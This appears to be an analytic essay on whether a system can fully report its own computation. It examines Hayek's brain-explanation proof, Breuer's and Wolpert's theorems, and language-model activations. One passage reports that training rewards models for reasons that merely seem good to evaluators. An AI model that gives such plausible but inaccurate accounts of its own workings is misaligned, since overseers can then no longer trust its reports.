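# Must an Intelligent System Fail to Report Its Own Computation in Full?

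## The claim, and what a full report would be

A self-report is an account that a system gives of its own workings. Examples include a person's explanation of a choice, a computer's copy of its memory written to disk, and a chatbot's description of how it added two numbers. Philosophers have long discussed how far people can know their own minds through introspection. Neuroscientists, physicists and computer scientists have since studied versions of the same question, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask it about language models. Some researchers in several of these fields have concluded that a self-report must always be incomplete. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no brain can fully explain itself, and physicists have proved theorems about observers who measure systems they are part of. But some short programs, called quines, print their own source code in full.

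The general argument for a shortfall has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable system has a very large number of possible internal states. An internal state is everything that, at one moment, fixes what the system will do next, such as the contents of a memory or the activity of a brain.
2. A report, whether a sentence, a number or a gesture, can take far fewer values.
3. Whatever does the reporting belongs to the system, so the act of reporting adds to what there is to report.
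4. Every self-report is therefore a lossy summary: it comes out the same for two or more different internal states, and nobody could work back from it to the state.

Recent writers tend to rely on one half of this argument. In *Tractatus de Conscientia*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a report turns a high-dimensional episode into a low-dimensional symbol, so different episodes can yield the same report, and no report is a full readout. In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) argues that because the reporter is inside the system, a complete report in real time would have to cover the process that produces the report, and that process would need reporting in turn. A system with bounded resources can avoid this regress only by compressing and selecting, which distorts the report, so Šekrst concludes that "no finite self-reporting system reaches the endpoint".

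Both arguments have a gap. Selecting does lose something, but compressing need not. A zip file is smaller than the original document, yet the document can be recovered from it exactly. Whether many episodes must share one symbol depends on how many episodes and symbols there are, and neither number can be inferred from the word "dimensional".

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) gives figures for the narrowness premise in people. It compares the tens of megabits per second that flow through the optic nerve with a limit of a few hundred bits per second for conscious report. If the optic nerve carried ten million bits per second and a person could report three hundred, one second of seeing would take more than nine hours to report. This is a fair measure of how little speech can carry, but a poorer measure of what people leave out about their own thinking,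 because it counts raw input, much of which repeats from one moment to the next.

### What there is to report

A full report is an output from which a reader could recover the stated target without error. We therefore need to specify both the target and what the reader already knows.

A full report might cover the system's code, meaning its program or its wiring. Code mostly stays fixed while the system runs, and it can be short. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes programs that carry a complete description of themselves, including the part that reads the description, so being inside the system does not prevent a reporter from describing its code in full. The report might instead cover the internal state at one instant, or the trace, which is the full sequence of internal states that led to a particular output. A trace is much longer than a state, but it can be just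 as easy to report, because in a deterministic system a reader can recompute it from the code, the starting state and the inputs. This may not work for future output, which can depend on chance and on inputs that have not arrived.

Whether a system can report its computation in full also depends on when it makes the report. A laptop going into hibernation freezes its programs, copies its memory to disk and switches off. When it wakes, it loads the copy and resumes where it stopped, so the copy can hardly have left much out. The programs have to be frozen because otherwise the memory would change before the copying ended. This example refutes the broader conclusion that every self-report loses something, but not Šekrst's argument, which concerns reports in real time.

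The laptop also has a disk to write to, outside the memory that it copies. Without the disk, the report has to fit inside the memory it describes. Suppose a machine has eight bits of memory (eight switches, each on or off), which makes 256 possible states, and must keep its report in the last four of those bits. Four bits can take only 16 values, so on average each report covers 16 states. But if the design always keeps the last four bits equal to the first four, only 16 of the 256 states ever occur, and each has a different report. A reader who knows the design can then recover the whole memory from the report, including the part that holds the report. Whether a full report is possible can therefore depend on whether it has to work for every possible state or only for the states that occur.

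### Counting states and counting numbers

If a system has more possible states than possible reports, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two states must share a report. A reader cannot tell from that report which of those states the system was in.

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so *b* bits can distinguish 2^*b* possibilities, and picking one item out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. If every state can occur, a report with fewer bits than the state it describes must lose information, but a long enough report need not. Premise 2 is therefore true of reports of some fixed length, or reports that a system must finish within some fixed time, but not of reports in general.

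The dimension of a description is how many separate numbers it contains. A description can be low-dimensional or lossy without being both. For example, interleaving the digits of 27 and 58 gives 2578. This halves the dimension by turning two numbers into one, but anyone who knows the method can undo it. Rounding each of a thousand measurements to the nearest whole number still leaves a thousand numbers, but permanently destroys information.

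Systems themselves may also have fewer dimensions than they appear to. *Dealing with complexity of biological systems* (2014) distinguishes objects with "reducible complexity", which have many variables but vary in only a few independent ways, from objects with no such simple structure. A short report might describe an object of the first kind completely. Sienicki and Sienicki infer that many episodes share each symbol because episodes are high-dimensional and symbols are low-dimensional. This inference needs the extra assumption that the episodes that actually happen outnumber the symbols. That is surely true when the report is a single spoken word, but someone would have to show it for a report of unlimited length.

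### Four limits, and what a law would need

A report can fall short for four quite different reasons.

A capacity limit arises when the report can take fewer values than the thing it describes. A self-inclusion limit arises when the report, or the process that makes it, is part of what the system must report. An access limit arises when no pathway carries the information to the part that reports. A training limit arises when nothing in learning or evolution rewarded accurate reports.

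Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a case where a model lacks the access and training it needs to report a setting, but not the capacity. They asked Google's Gemini models whether their sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, was high or low. The model has no direct access to the temperature and was not trained to detect it, so it could answer correctly only by inferring the temperature from its own earlier text, for example from how erratic the wording was. One word would be enough to report whether the temperature was high or low, and an engineer could quickly give the model access by adding the number to its input.

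Training can also actively work against accuracy. Šekrst points out that developers reward models for giving reasons that seem good, safe or thorough to human evaluators, and a model can get better at giving such reasons without describing its computation any more accurately.

Only capacity and self-inclusion could give rise to a law. If these limits can be proved, they follow from counting or logic and hold for any design that meets the conditions. Missing pathways and missing rewards are facts about particular systems, and a builder can add either. But a capacity limit can also take the form of an access limit. If a system has far more internal activity than its reporting part can take in, some of that activity must go unconnected, though the design still determines which.

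Even a true law of this kind might have nothing to do with intelligence. To be a law of intelligence, it would have to show that every system above some level of ability has the gap because of that ability. A memory chip full of random digits has as many possible states as the same chip running a chess program, and a one-word report falls equally short of both. A defender can reply that ability requires size, so in practice able systems have a lot to report. The defender may be right, but then size explains the gap, and the defender must still rule out an able system with a longer report. The hibernating laptop makes that difficult, since it copies its memory just as well when its program plays chess at grandmaster level.

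*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) offers a proof that no physically realizable agent can model itself completely. An agent stores information in a finite number of stable physical configurations, as a memory cell stores a one or a zero. Each configuration is compatible with a vast number of arrangements of the underlying matter, and a self-model that works only with stored values cannot distinguish between arrangements that share the same value. A further proposition states that two such arrangements can later produce different stored values, in which case the agent could not have deduced its own future from what it had stored.

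Fagan attributes the limit to finite storage, explicitly not to any paradox of self-reference, and holds that intelligence could grow indefinitely without removing it. The limit therefore applies to finite physical things in general. The first proof covers even a light switch, which has two positions and countless arrangements of atoms in each. How much the proof matters also depends on what the system is supposed to report. Engineers build digital memory so that differences between arrangements that store the same value don't affect what the machine does next. For a machine like that, the internal state as premise 1 defines it consists of the stored values, and Fagan's proof leaves open whether the machine can report those.

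### One vector, written out

We can put numbers on all this for language models, because their builders can read every internal quantity. A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these lists, each layer turning every token's list into a new one. A token's list at a given layer, for a given text, is called an activation, and it is a vector. The calculation also uses a large set of other numbers, the weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

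An activation vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of those numbers. Spelling out the vector therefore takes about 3,950 tokens, which is several pages of text. If the model can report only one token, each possible token must stand for about 2^65,519 different vectors on average.

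Real models have almost exactly these proportions. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the model was trained at 16-bit precision and keeps its predecessor's token vocabulary, which *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) puts at 100,352 entries. Writing out the layer outputs for a single token of text would take about 126,000 tokens, at 3,950 tokens for each of the 32 vectors. In the first stages of its training, Olmo 3 worked with sequences of 8,192 tokens, which is enough to write out two vectors.

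The third premise applies here because each token of the report also passes through the same 32 layers and produces 32 new vectors. Each token reports 16.6 bits but adds about two million bits that still have to be reported. By the time the model has written its 126,000 tokens, it would need about 16 billion more to report the new activations.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, compared tokens and activations in the same way, and *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* discusses the comparison. It describes two losses of information, one when the last vector becomes a set of probabilities and another when the model picks a single token. It also includes a reply that the vocabulary may sort vectors into the categories people care about, so that the lost information is superfluous. That may be right for continuing a text, but a full report of the state would have to include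 the superfluous information too.

A better reply is that the sum counts every vector that 65,536 bits could encode, and the model never produces most of them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The first position has 100,352 possible tokens, so the vectors there can take at most 100,352 joint values across all 32 layers, and naming the token is enough to specify all 32 vectors.

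The final vector also determines the text that produced it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models different texts almost surely give different final vectors. For any two texts, the distance between their final vectors is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by giving one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and training does not move them into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two texts with the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result to the model's output probabilities. If the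 extension holds, the first of the two losses does not erase the text, and the information needed to recover it is lost when the model picks one token.

The proof treats activations as numbers with unlimited digits, so it doesn't fully carry over to models that store them in 16 bits. Once texts run past about 3,950 tokens, there are more possible texts than vectors of 16-bit numbers, so by the pigeonhole principle some texts must produce the same vector, even if nobody ever finds such a pair.

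Someone who has the weights and the text can rerun the model, with the same arithmetic in the same order, and recover every activation exactly. A model that only quotes its input has therefore given that reader a full report of its trace. The 16 billion tokens are no longer needed either, because the report's tokens are themselves text that the reader can feed through the model. A reader without the weights would need those too, at about one token per weight, or seven billion tokens. That report would be long but finite, and it would need to be written only once. Olmo 3 could write it only if someone gave it the file of weights, because no pathway in such a model carries the values of its weights to its output.

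## Hayek's argument that no brain can fully explain itself

A model could report its code by copying out its file of weights, but this would not explain what the code does. Hayek's argument is about explanation. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology, he tried to prove that nothing can explain an object as complex as itself, so a human brain can never fully explain its own operations. The book grew out of a manuscript he wrote as a law student in 1920. According to *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015), Hayek returned to the manuscript in 1945, partly to oppose behaviourism, a school of psychology that avoided all talk of mental states. By then he could also draw on cybernetics, the new study of control and communication in animals and machines.

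### Explaining the principle and explaining the detail

Hayek thought of the brain as a sorting device. A nerve impulse gets its meaning from the further impulses it sets off, which depend on the other impulses that arrive with it. Impulses belong to the same class if they have the same effects when they arrive with the same other impulses. Experience builds a lasting network of these connections, which Hayek compares to a construction set because it supplies the parts for a temporary model of any particular situation. Explaining an event means building such a model of it in the brain. The model shows which elements the result depended on, and how the result would have changed if one of them had been different.

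A full report of a trace would not be enough for an explanation in Hayek's sense, because a trace only records what happened once. Hayek's model must also yield correct predictions for other circumstances, so it has to work like the thing it explains.

Any such explanation covers a class of cases and leaves out some features of each one. Someone who knows how gears turn a pair of hands at constant speeds understands clocks in general, but can't tell where the hands of a particular clock will be at a particular moment. Hayek calls this an explanation of the principle, and contrasts it with an explanation of the detail, which would predict particular events. The difference is one of degree, and people can usually get closer to the detail by adding to the model, though practical obstacles sometimes stop them. Physicists know how waves form and travel across water, but they will probably never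 predict the shape of the wave at a given spot on the ocean at a given moment.

Hayek claimed that there is an absolute limit to explaining the mind, as well as practical ones. Philippe Mach, who translated *The Sensory Order* into French as *L'ordre sensoriel* (2001), interprets the absolute limit as a logical one that scientific progress could not change.

### The proof

Hayek's proof starts from the premise that a device must be more complex than the objects it classifies. Explaining is a kind of classifying, so a device could explain only things less complex than itself. The blog post *but our brain can't understand the picture* (2020) quotes a weaker version, in which an apparatus cannot explain anything more complex than itself. That version would not rule out a brain explaining itself, since no brain is more complex than itself. Hayek's conclusion requires the stronger version, which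 also rules out explaining things of equal complexity.

To prove it, Hayek needs a way to put a number on complexity. Imagine a machine that sorts buttons by three yes-or-no questions: is the button metal, is it round, and does it have four holes? The argument then runs as follows:

1. The complexity of an object is the number of headings under which the machine classifies it. Properties that the machine ignores don't count. Each button scores three.
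2. The machine must respond differently to any two buttons that differ under any heading. It therefore needs a response for each combination of answers, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For *n* questions the number is 2^*n*. (Hayek prints 2^(*n*+1), which is twice the correct figure, but the argument needs only a number that grows much faster than *n*.)
3. The complexity of the machine is the number of classes it can tell apart. The machine scores eight and the buttons score three. With 20 questions, each button would score 20 and the machine more than a million.
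4. A model represents an arrangement of many elements, and the possible arrangements differ in more ways than the single elements do. A device that can model all of them must be more complex still, because it must also represent how each element would behave in other situations.
5. The brain is a device of this kind, so it can never explain in detail a brain as complex as itself.

Step 2 also holds when the questions have more than two possible answers. If a machine sorts objects by five attributes that can each take ten values, any one object falls into only five classes, but the machine has to tell apart 10^5 = 100,000 combinations.

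Hayek gives two examples. A machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond to many lengths, though each object has only one. A calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999 cannot show how many different calculations it can perform. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, and 499,999,999 pairs that add up to 999,999,998. These two totals alone give 999,999,999 additions, which is already the largest number the machine can show.

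None of these steps depends on the brain studying itself. If the proof worked, it would also show that you can't explain your neighbour's brain, so it would establish a capacity limit rather than a self-inclusion limit.

### Does the counting work?

Hayek measures the button's complexity by the number of its attributes, but the machine's by the number of possible combinations of those attributes. If we measure both in the same way, the difference disappears. A button with three yes-or-no attributes takes three bits to describe. A machine with three on-off switches has eight settings, one for each kind of button, and its setting also takes three bits to describe. To register a button, the machine needs exactly as many switches as the button has attributes.

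A tape measure has one length but can indicate hundreds. By Hayek's reckoning, this makes it more complex than anything it measures, including another tape measure of the same make. So Hayek's proposition can be true of a device that classifies objects of its own kind.

A defender can repair the argument. We want to explain how a brain responds to each input, so a full classification of a brain needs a heading for every response. Hayek hints at this when he remarks that a scheme for classifying classification schemes would have to be still more complex. Suppose each button machine sorts eight kinds of button into two bins. Each kind can go into either bin, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible machines. A machine with eight settings can't have a different setting for each of them. With four questions instead of three, a machine would have 16 settings, but there would be 65,536 possible machines.

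This version is valid. It has the same form as the mathematician Georg Cantor's theorem that any collection has more sub-collections than members. O'Shea (2020), in *Hayek's Spiritual Science*, lists Cantor among the sources Hayek found most convincing, though Hayek's proof doesn't mention him.

But the repaired argument is about recognising every possible machine of a kind, and a machine that explains itself has to describe only one. A list of eight entries, saying which bin each kind of button goes into, describes one button machine completely. Likewise, a brain that explained itself would need a model of one brain, not a separate response for every possible brain.

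A short rule can cover many situations, which weakens one answer Hayek could give, that the model has to cover the enormous number of situations even one brain meets. Hayek explains how such a rule works earlier in the same book. Suppose there are three groups of ten events, and any combination of one event from each group produces the same result. An animal would have to learn a thousand combinations if it learned each separately, but it needs only one rule if it treats the events in each group as equivalent. Hayek concludes that classification greatly reduces the complexity of the apparatus required.

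The calculating machine could also get around its limit. It can add 250,000,000,000,000,000 pairs of different numbers without exceeding its nine-digit display. That count has 18 digits, but the machine could show the first nine and then the other nine. Hayek's comparison assumes that the machine must show its whole answer at once.

### A computer that runs a description of its equal

The theory of computation provides a more general objection. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine of the same broad type. Its storage holds the other machine's rules and a record of that machine's current state. The universal machine looks up the rule for that state, uses it to update the record, and repeats. The part that does this is small and fixed, but because it handles the rules one at a time, it can imitate machines with many more rules than it has, as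 well as an exact copy of itself.

Ordinary computers routinely simulate their equals. A laptop, for example, can simulate another laptop of the same model. The simulation needs space for everything in the simulated memory, plus some for the simulating program, so the real laptop has to use its disk or simulate a machine with slightly less memory. The simulated laptop also runs more slowly than the real one. So explaining an equal, in Hayek's sense of having a working model of it, takes some extra storage and time, but not a machine of a higher order of complexity.

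Hayek could hardly reply that brains are nothing like machines, since one of the illustrations in his proof is a calculating machine. In an earlier chapter, he describes automatic pilots and the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns as purposive. He writes that they differ from a brain in that respect "merely in degree and not in kind".

A person with a pencil and enough paper could also follow Turing's procedure. Given a complete description of a brain, even their own, they could work out what it would do next, one connection at a time. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so updating them all once, at one per second, would take about three million years. This is hopeless for the same sort of reason as predicting the ocean wave.

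### What Hayek could reply

The best reply on Hayek's behalf is to rule out outside storage. Hayek takes explanation to mean forming a model in the brain, but the person with the pencil formed one on paper, and the laptop likewise needed its disk. A machine with no outside storage has to keep the model in part of its own memory, and that part has fewer possible states than the whole. Hayek also makes this argument earlier in the book, where he says that a structure containing a model to guide its actions must be more complex than the model, and therefore more complex than anything the model can reproduce.

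This argument is better than the counting of classes, but, as the eight-bit memory showed, a part can describe the whole exactly if the whole uses only some of its possible states. The brain surely has some redundancy, since neighbouring cells often do similar things. Combinatorics can't tell us whether it has enough to fit an exact compressed model of itself; we would have to study brains to find out. It would be surprising if it did, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

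Hayek also has two arguments that do depend on self-reference. One is that to explain our own knowledge, we would have to act on it and, at the same moment, also know what determined it. If having the explanation is part of what we are thinking, this rules out a complete explanation of what we are thinking now, but not of what we were thinking a minute ago.

The other argument, a regress like Šekrst's, is that a complete picture of the world would have to include a picture of the picture, and so on forever. But programs that print their own code avoid such a regress. It is a more serious problem when the picture has to capture the exact present state of a system, and the physicist Thomas Breuer later proved a theorem about observers in that position.

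Hayek thought a brain could not completely explain even one of its own thoughts. In his theory, a mental event is defined by its relations to all other mental events, so nobody could explain one in purely physical terms without explaining all of them. This argument depends on how closely mental events are connected, which Hayek does not measure. He says that people can predict events in the outside world only because much of that world consists of nearly self-contained parts. If the brain also has such parts, someone might explain one of them in detail while knowing little about the rest.

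### The machine that Hayek allows

Hayek argues that no brain can explain itself, but he grants that people might build a machine that explains the brain. Even if they knew only the principle on which the brain works, they might build one that fully reproduces the brain's action and predicts what it will do in different circumstances. Hayek sees no contradiction in this, and compares it to building a calculator that solves problems nobody has solved before. The builders know the rules the calculator follows, but they don't know the answers until it produces them.

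The concession narrows the claim considerably, because the limit on detailed explanation now applies only when the brain itself does the explaining. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* attributes to Hayek the view that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind. This is stronger than the claim in *The Sensory Order*, which leaves open whether a machine could.

It also seems to conflict with the book's closing paragraph, where Hayek says that we will never be able to say which physical events correspond to a particular mental event. With the machine, we could presumably find out. Hayek might answer that reading the machine's output is different from understanding it, because the model would still be outside our heads. That distinction is reasonable, but it would also rule out many of the explanations in modern science. We say that meteorologists can explain a storm, even though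 none of them can hold a computer model of the atmosphere in their head.

A defender might add that people and their machine together make a larger system, which still can't explain itself. Hayek similarly says that a more complex brain might explain ours but not itself. Like Fagan's limit, this hierarchy would apply to a coin sorter as much as to a brain, so it doesn't depend on intelligence.

### Gödel, closure and politics

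According to *but our brain can't understand the picture*, Hayek regarded the mind's inability to explain itself as a generalised case of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Roughly, Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, if a mechanical procedure can list them, leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable. A stronger set of axioms can prove such a statement but leaves others unprovable, much as a more complex brain, in Hayek's argument, could explain ours but not itself.

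The comparison with Gödel's theorem doesn't support Hayek's premise that a device can't contain a description of something as complex as itself. The theorem limits what a system can prove, but its proof relies on describing the system's rules completely within the system.

Another post on the same blog, *Cognitive Closure* (2008), links Hayek to the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argues that human minds may lack the concepts needed to understand how brains produce consciousness. The post presents Hayek's point as one about self-reference, that the instrument of explanation can't also be its object. That version fits the argument about time but not the main proof, which would also apply to other people's brains. McGinn's limit comes from the particular concepts that humans can form, so a different kind of mind might not have it, whereas Hayek's was supposed to hold for any classifying device.

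Other commentators have been more interested in the political implications. *Beyond Complexity* (2011) describes a common reading in which *The Sensory Order* demonstrates that the mind can never fully explain itself, and so strengthens Hayek's case against the idea that reason can redesign society. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* similarly says the theory offers a compelling defence of the market system.

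But the political argument doesn't need an absolute limit. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* develops Hayek's later work on complex phenomena, which scientists may lack both the data and an adequate theory to explain, so their predictions become less specific. These practical limits are enough to cause problems for a central planner. If a government needed three million years of arithmetic to explain its citizens' decisions, it could no more use that explanation to run an economy than if the explanation were logically impossible.

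## An observer measuring a system that contains it

Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Unlike Hayek's main proof, Breuer's depends on the observer being part of what it observes. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

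An observer here is any physical thing whose state after a measurement records the result, such as a thermometer in a room. If the thermometer has to measure the state of the whole room, it must also measure itself.

### The theorem and its proof

In the classical case, let *s* be a state of the whole system, and let *R*(*s*) be the observer's part of that state. In the room example, *s* describes every molecule in the room, and *R*(*s*) describes only those in the thermometer. After the measurement, the observer has access only to its own state, so *R*(*s*) is its record.

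The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2002) describes the map Breuer uses to link records to states. The map, here called *I*, takes any set *X* of observer states and gives the set *I*(*X*) of all system states compatible with the observer being in one of the states in *X*. Breuer uses sets because a reading such as "21 degrees" covers many slightly different conditions of the thermometer. The observer can distinguish two system states, *s* and *t*, if *I*(*X*) contains one but not the other for some set *X*.

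The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the map is consistent, so *I*(*X*) contains exactly those states *s* for which *R*(*s*) is in *X*. The second is proper inclusion, which means that at least two states of the system differ only outside the observer.

The proof is then short:

1. By proper inclusion, there are two different states *s* and *t* with *R*(*s*) = *R*(*t*).
2. Take any set *X* of observer states. If *R*(*s*) is in *X*, then so is *R*(*t*), because they are the same. By consistency, *I*(*X*) contains both *s* and *t*.
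3. If *R*(*s*) is not in *X*, then neither is *R*(*t*), and *I*(*X*) contains neither state.
4. So no set of records separates *s* from *t*, and the observer cannot distinguish them.

The proof compares states at a single instant, so it holds however the system changes over time. It also covers systems with infinitely many states, because it doesn't rely on counting them. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) expresses the result by saying that inferring the full state from the observer's record can be ambiguous.

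In the quantum version, according to *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), Breuer assumed that the observer's part of the state is its "reduced state", which gives the right probabilities for any measurement on the observer alone. Suppose a small lamp comes on if an electron's spin is up and stays off if it is down. Quantum mechanics allows the electron and lamp to be in an equal superposition of "up and on" and "down and off". The two parts can combine with a plus sign or a minus sign, giving different states that a suitable measurement on the electron and lamp together can distinguish. But the lamp's reduced state is the same in both cases, with a probability of one half for "on". More generally, no observer can measure all the quantum correlations between itself and something else, though an apparatus outside both can.

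Breuer's argument does not depend on the observer's intelligence. A thermostat in a room satisfies its assumptions, and so does a physicist in the same room. The physicist can distinguish far more states of the room than the thermostat can, but neither can distinguish them all.

### A machine with three bits

If a machine has three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and stores its record in *a* and *b*, it has eight possible states but only four possible records.

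| Record (*a*, *b*) | States with this record (*a*, *b*, *c*) |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 and 001 |
| 01 | 010 and 011 |
| 10 | 100 and 101 |
| 11 | 110 and 111 |

Each record is compatible with two states, because it contains no information about *c*. The eight states form 28 pairs, and the record doesn't separate four of them. This loss is modest, and the theorem guarantees an even smaller one, since proper inclusion requires only one pair of states that the observer can't separate. If a machine had a thousand bits and its record contained 999 of them, each record would still be compatible with only two states.

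Counting pairs makes the record look more complete than it is. If only *a* held the record, it would separate 16 of the 28 pairs, yet each reading would leave four possible states. By any measure, the loss depends on how much of the system lies outside the record, which Breuer's theorem doesn't specify. So the theorem doesn't support the claim that a self-report must be a thin summary, and that claim needs separate evidence about the size of the record.

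Now suppose we give the machine a one-bit notebook, and it copies *c* into it. The record and the notebook together distinguish all eight states. This is consistent with the theorem, because the notebook is outside the system it helps to describe. If we also want to describe the notebook, there are four bits and 16 possible states, but *a*, *b* and the notebook have only eight possible combinations of values. Each combination fits two states, one in which the notebook matches *c* and one in which the copying went wrong. If the copying never goes wrong, only the first occurs, and a reader who knows this can recover all four bits.

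Extra time helps a machine report its own state less than extra storage does. Suppose that at each tick of a clock every bit moves one place to the right, and the last bit moves to the front, so the contents *abc* become *cab*. An outsider who writes down the record at two successive ticks sees *a* and *b*, then *c* and *a*, and so learns the whole starting state. The machine can't do this by itself, because by the second tick *b* has moved out of the record and the machine has nowhere else to keep it. However long it waits, its four possible records can't distinguish all eight possible starting states. The hibernating laptop could report its full state because it had a disk as well as time.

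The remaining option is to forbid some states, as in the eight-bit memory. Suppose the design sets *c* to 1 when *a* and *b* differ, and to 0 when they are the same. Computer memory uses "parity bits" like this to detect errors. Only the states 000, 011, 101 and 110 can now occur, and no two of them share a record. Proper inclusion therefore fails, and the machine's two-bit record fully reports its three-bit state, including the record itself.

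### When the rest follows from the record

A system can contain a complete description of itself if the rest of the system can be computed from that description in every state that actually occurs. People who deny that this is possible often assume that the description must be as large as the system. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of their own environment, argues that an agent modelling its environment in every detail would need a self-model as "big" as the whole agent, and concludes that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". This is true of an uncompressed copy, but a compressed one may fit, and it doesn't have to contain a further copy of itself.

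An observer's record can capture the state of the whole system without an infinite regress, because the record only has to describe what surrounds it. Suppose the state of the system is a long file, and the record takes up one stretch of it. We remove that stretch and compress the rest of the file. If the compressed version fits in the gap, we put it there as the record. A reader can then unpack the record to recover everything outside the gap, and fill the gap with the record itself, which they already have.

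This method works for very few of the possible files. Suppose the file has 1,000 bits and the hole has 100. The other 900 bits can take 2^900 values, but the hole can take only 2^100, so at most one in 2^800 of those values can have its own record. But the method only has to work for the files that occur, and these may be extremely regular.

If the hole takes up at least half of the file, plain copying is enough, as in the eight-bit memory. If our three-bit machine copied *c* into *b*, its record would match its whole state, but the copying would erase the old value of *b*. An outside observer with a large enough notebook can match a different reading to each of the eight states, but an observer inside the system can make its record match the rest of the system only by ensuring that some of those states no longer occur.

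Even that isn't possible in a closed system with reversible laws. Different states never merge under such laws, so if eight states are possible at the start, eight are possible at every later time. The system must retain the information in the old value of *b*, because there is no outside to move it to. Any regularity that lets the observer describe the whole system must therefore have been present from the beginning.

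*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) studies agents that their own environment simulates, and uses a measure that helps to make the condition precise. The algorithmic complexity of a string *x*, given a string *y*, is

K(*x*|*y*) = min{|*c*| : U(*c*, *y*) = *x*}.

Here U is a fixed universal computer, *c* is a program and |*c*| is its length. K(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* from *y*. For self-description, *y* is the record and *x* is the rest of the system. The reader doesn't know in advance which state the system is in, so a single short program, known to the reader, must turn every record that occurs into the matching state of the rest of the system, which a low K(*x*|*y*) for one state doesn't guarantee.

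A simulated world with simple rules and a simple starting state could meet this condition. The rules, the start and the number of steps so far determine everything in it, and even after a million steps the step count takes only 20 bits. An agent in that world with a few thousand bits of memory might hold a complete description of the world, itself included. It would have to learn the rules and the step count and work out which part of the world it was. Unpacking the description would mean running the world again from the start, so even a complete description might be useless for any decision the agent had to make in time.

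A computer whose memory contains mostly known software and blank space could also meet the condition for its stored values. No brain, thermometer or other warm object is likely to meet it for its complete physical state because, as in Fagan's proof, any one reading is compatible with a vast number of arrangements of the molecules. Breuer's theorem therefore applies to the complete physical state of every observer we are likely to meet, but whether it applies to the states that matter to a computation depends on which of those states occur.

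### Wolpert's inference devices

The parity-bit machine escapes Breuer's theorem, but not a limit that David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, proved for observation, prediction and memory. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives all three the same structure. Someone sets up a device, which may include a person, to answer a yes-or-no question, and the device later gives an answer. Both the setup and the answer are facts about the history of the universe. A device "infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device will correctly answer whether the quantity has that value.

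Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three possible histories:

| History | Setup | Answer | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | 1 |
| B | 2 | no | 1 |
| C | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers the question "Is the quantity 1?", because it answers yes in history A and no in history C. With setup 2, it correctly answers "Is the quantity 2?", because it answers no in history B, the only history with that setup. The device therefore infers the quantity. Wolpert acknowledges that this definition is generous, since a device counts as inferring the quantity even if it is right by accident.

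But even by this generous standard, no device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would have to correctly answer "Is your answer no?", and the correct reply is yes exactly when the device answers no. No setup can make the device answer correctly, so every device has at least one quantity it can't infer.

Wolpert applies this to an intellect imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Suppose the intellect must answer a yes-or-no question at 11 o'clock. The laws of physics determine what each state of the universe in which it answers yes will become by noon, and these noon states form a set. The question is whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. If the intellect answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside. It is wrong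 either way, however fast it computes, and even if someone gives it the right answer beforehand.

Waiting until after the event doesn't help either. The questioner can use the laws of physics to trace the possible answers back to an earlier time, and ask about the universe at that time instead. Delay helped with the hibernating laptop because the target was a frozen state that didn't depend on the report's content, whereas Wolpert's questioner chooses the target so that it depends on the answer.

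A second device may be able to infer what the first cannot. Wolpert shows that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it, so the theorem doesn't identify any fact that is beyond all observers. But two devices can't both infer each other if each can have any setup regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and ask Alice whether Bob is *not* answering yes. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong. Putting several devices under an overseer doesn't help, because the whole team then counts as one device with its own answer.

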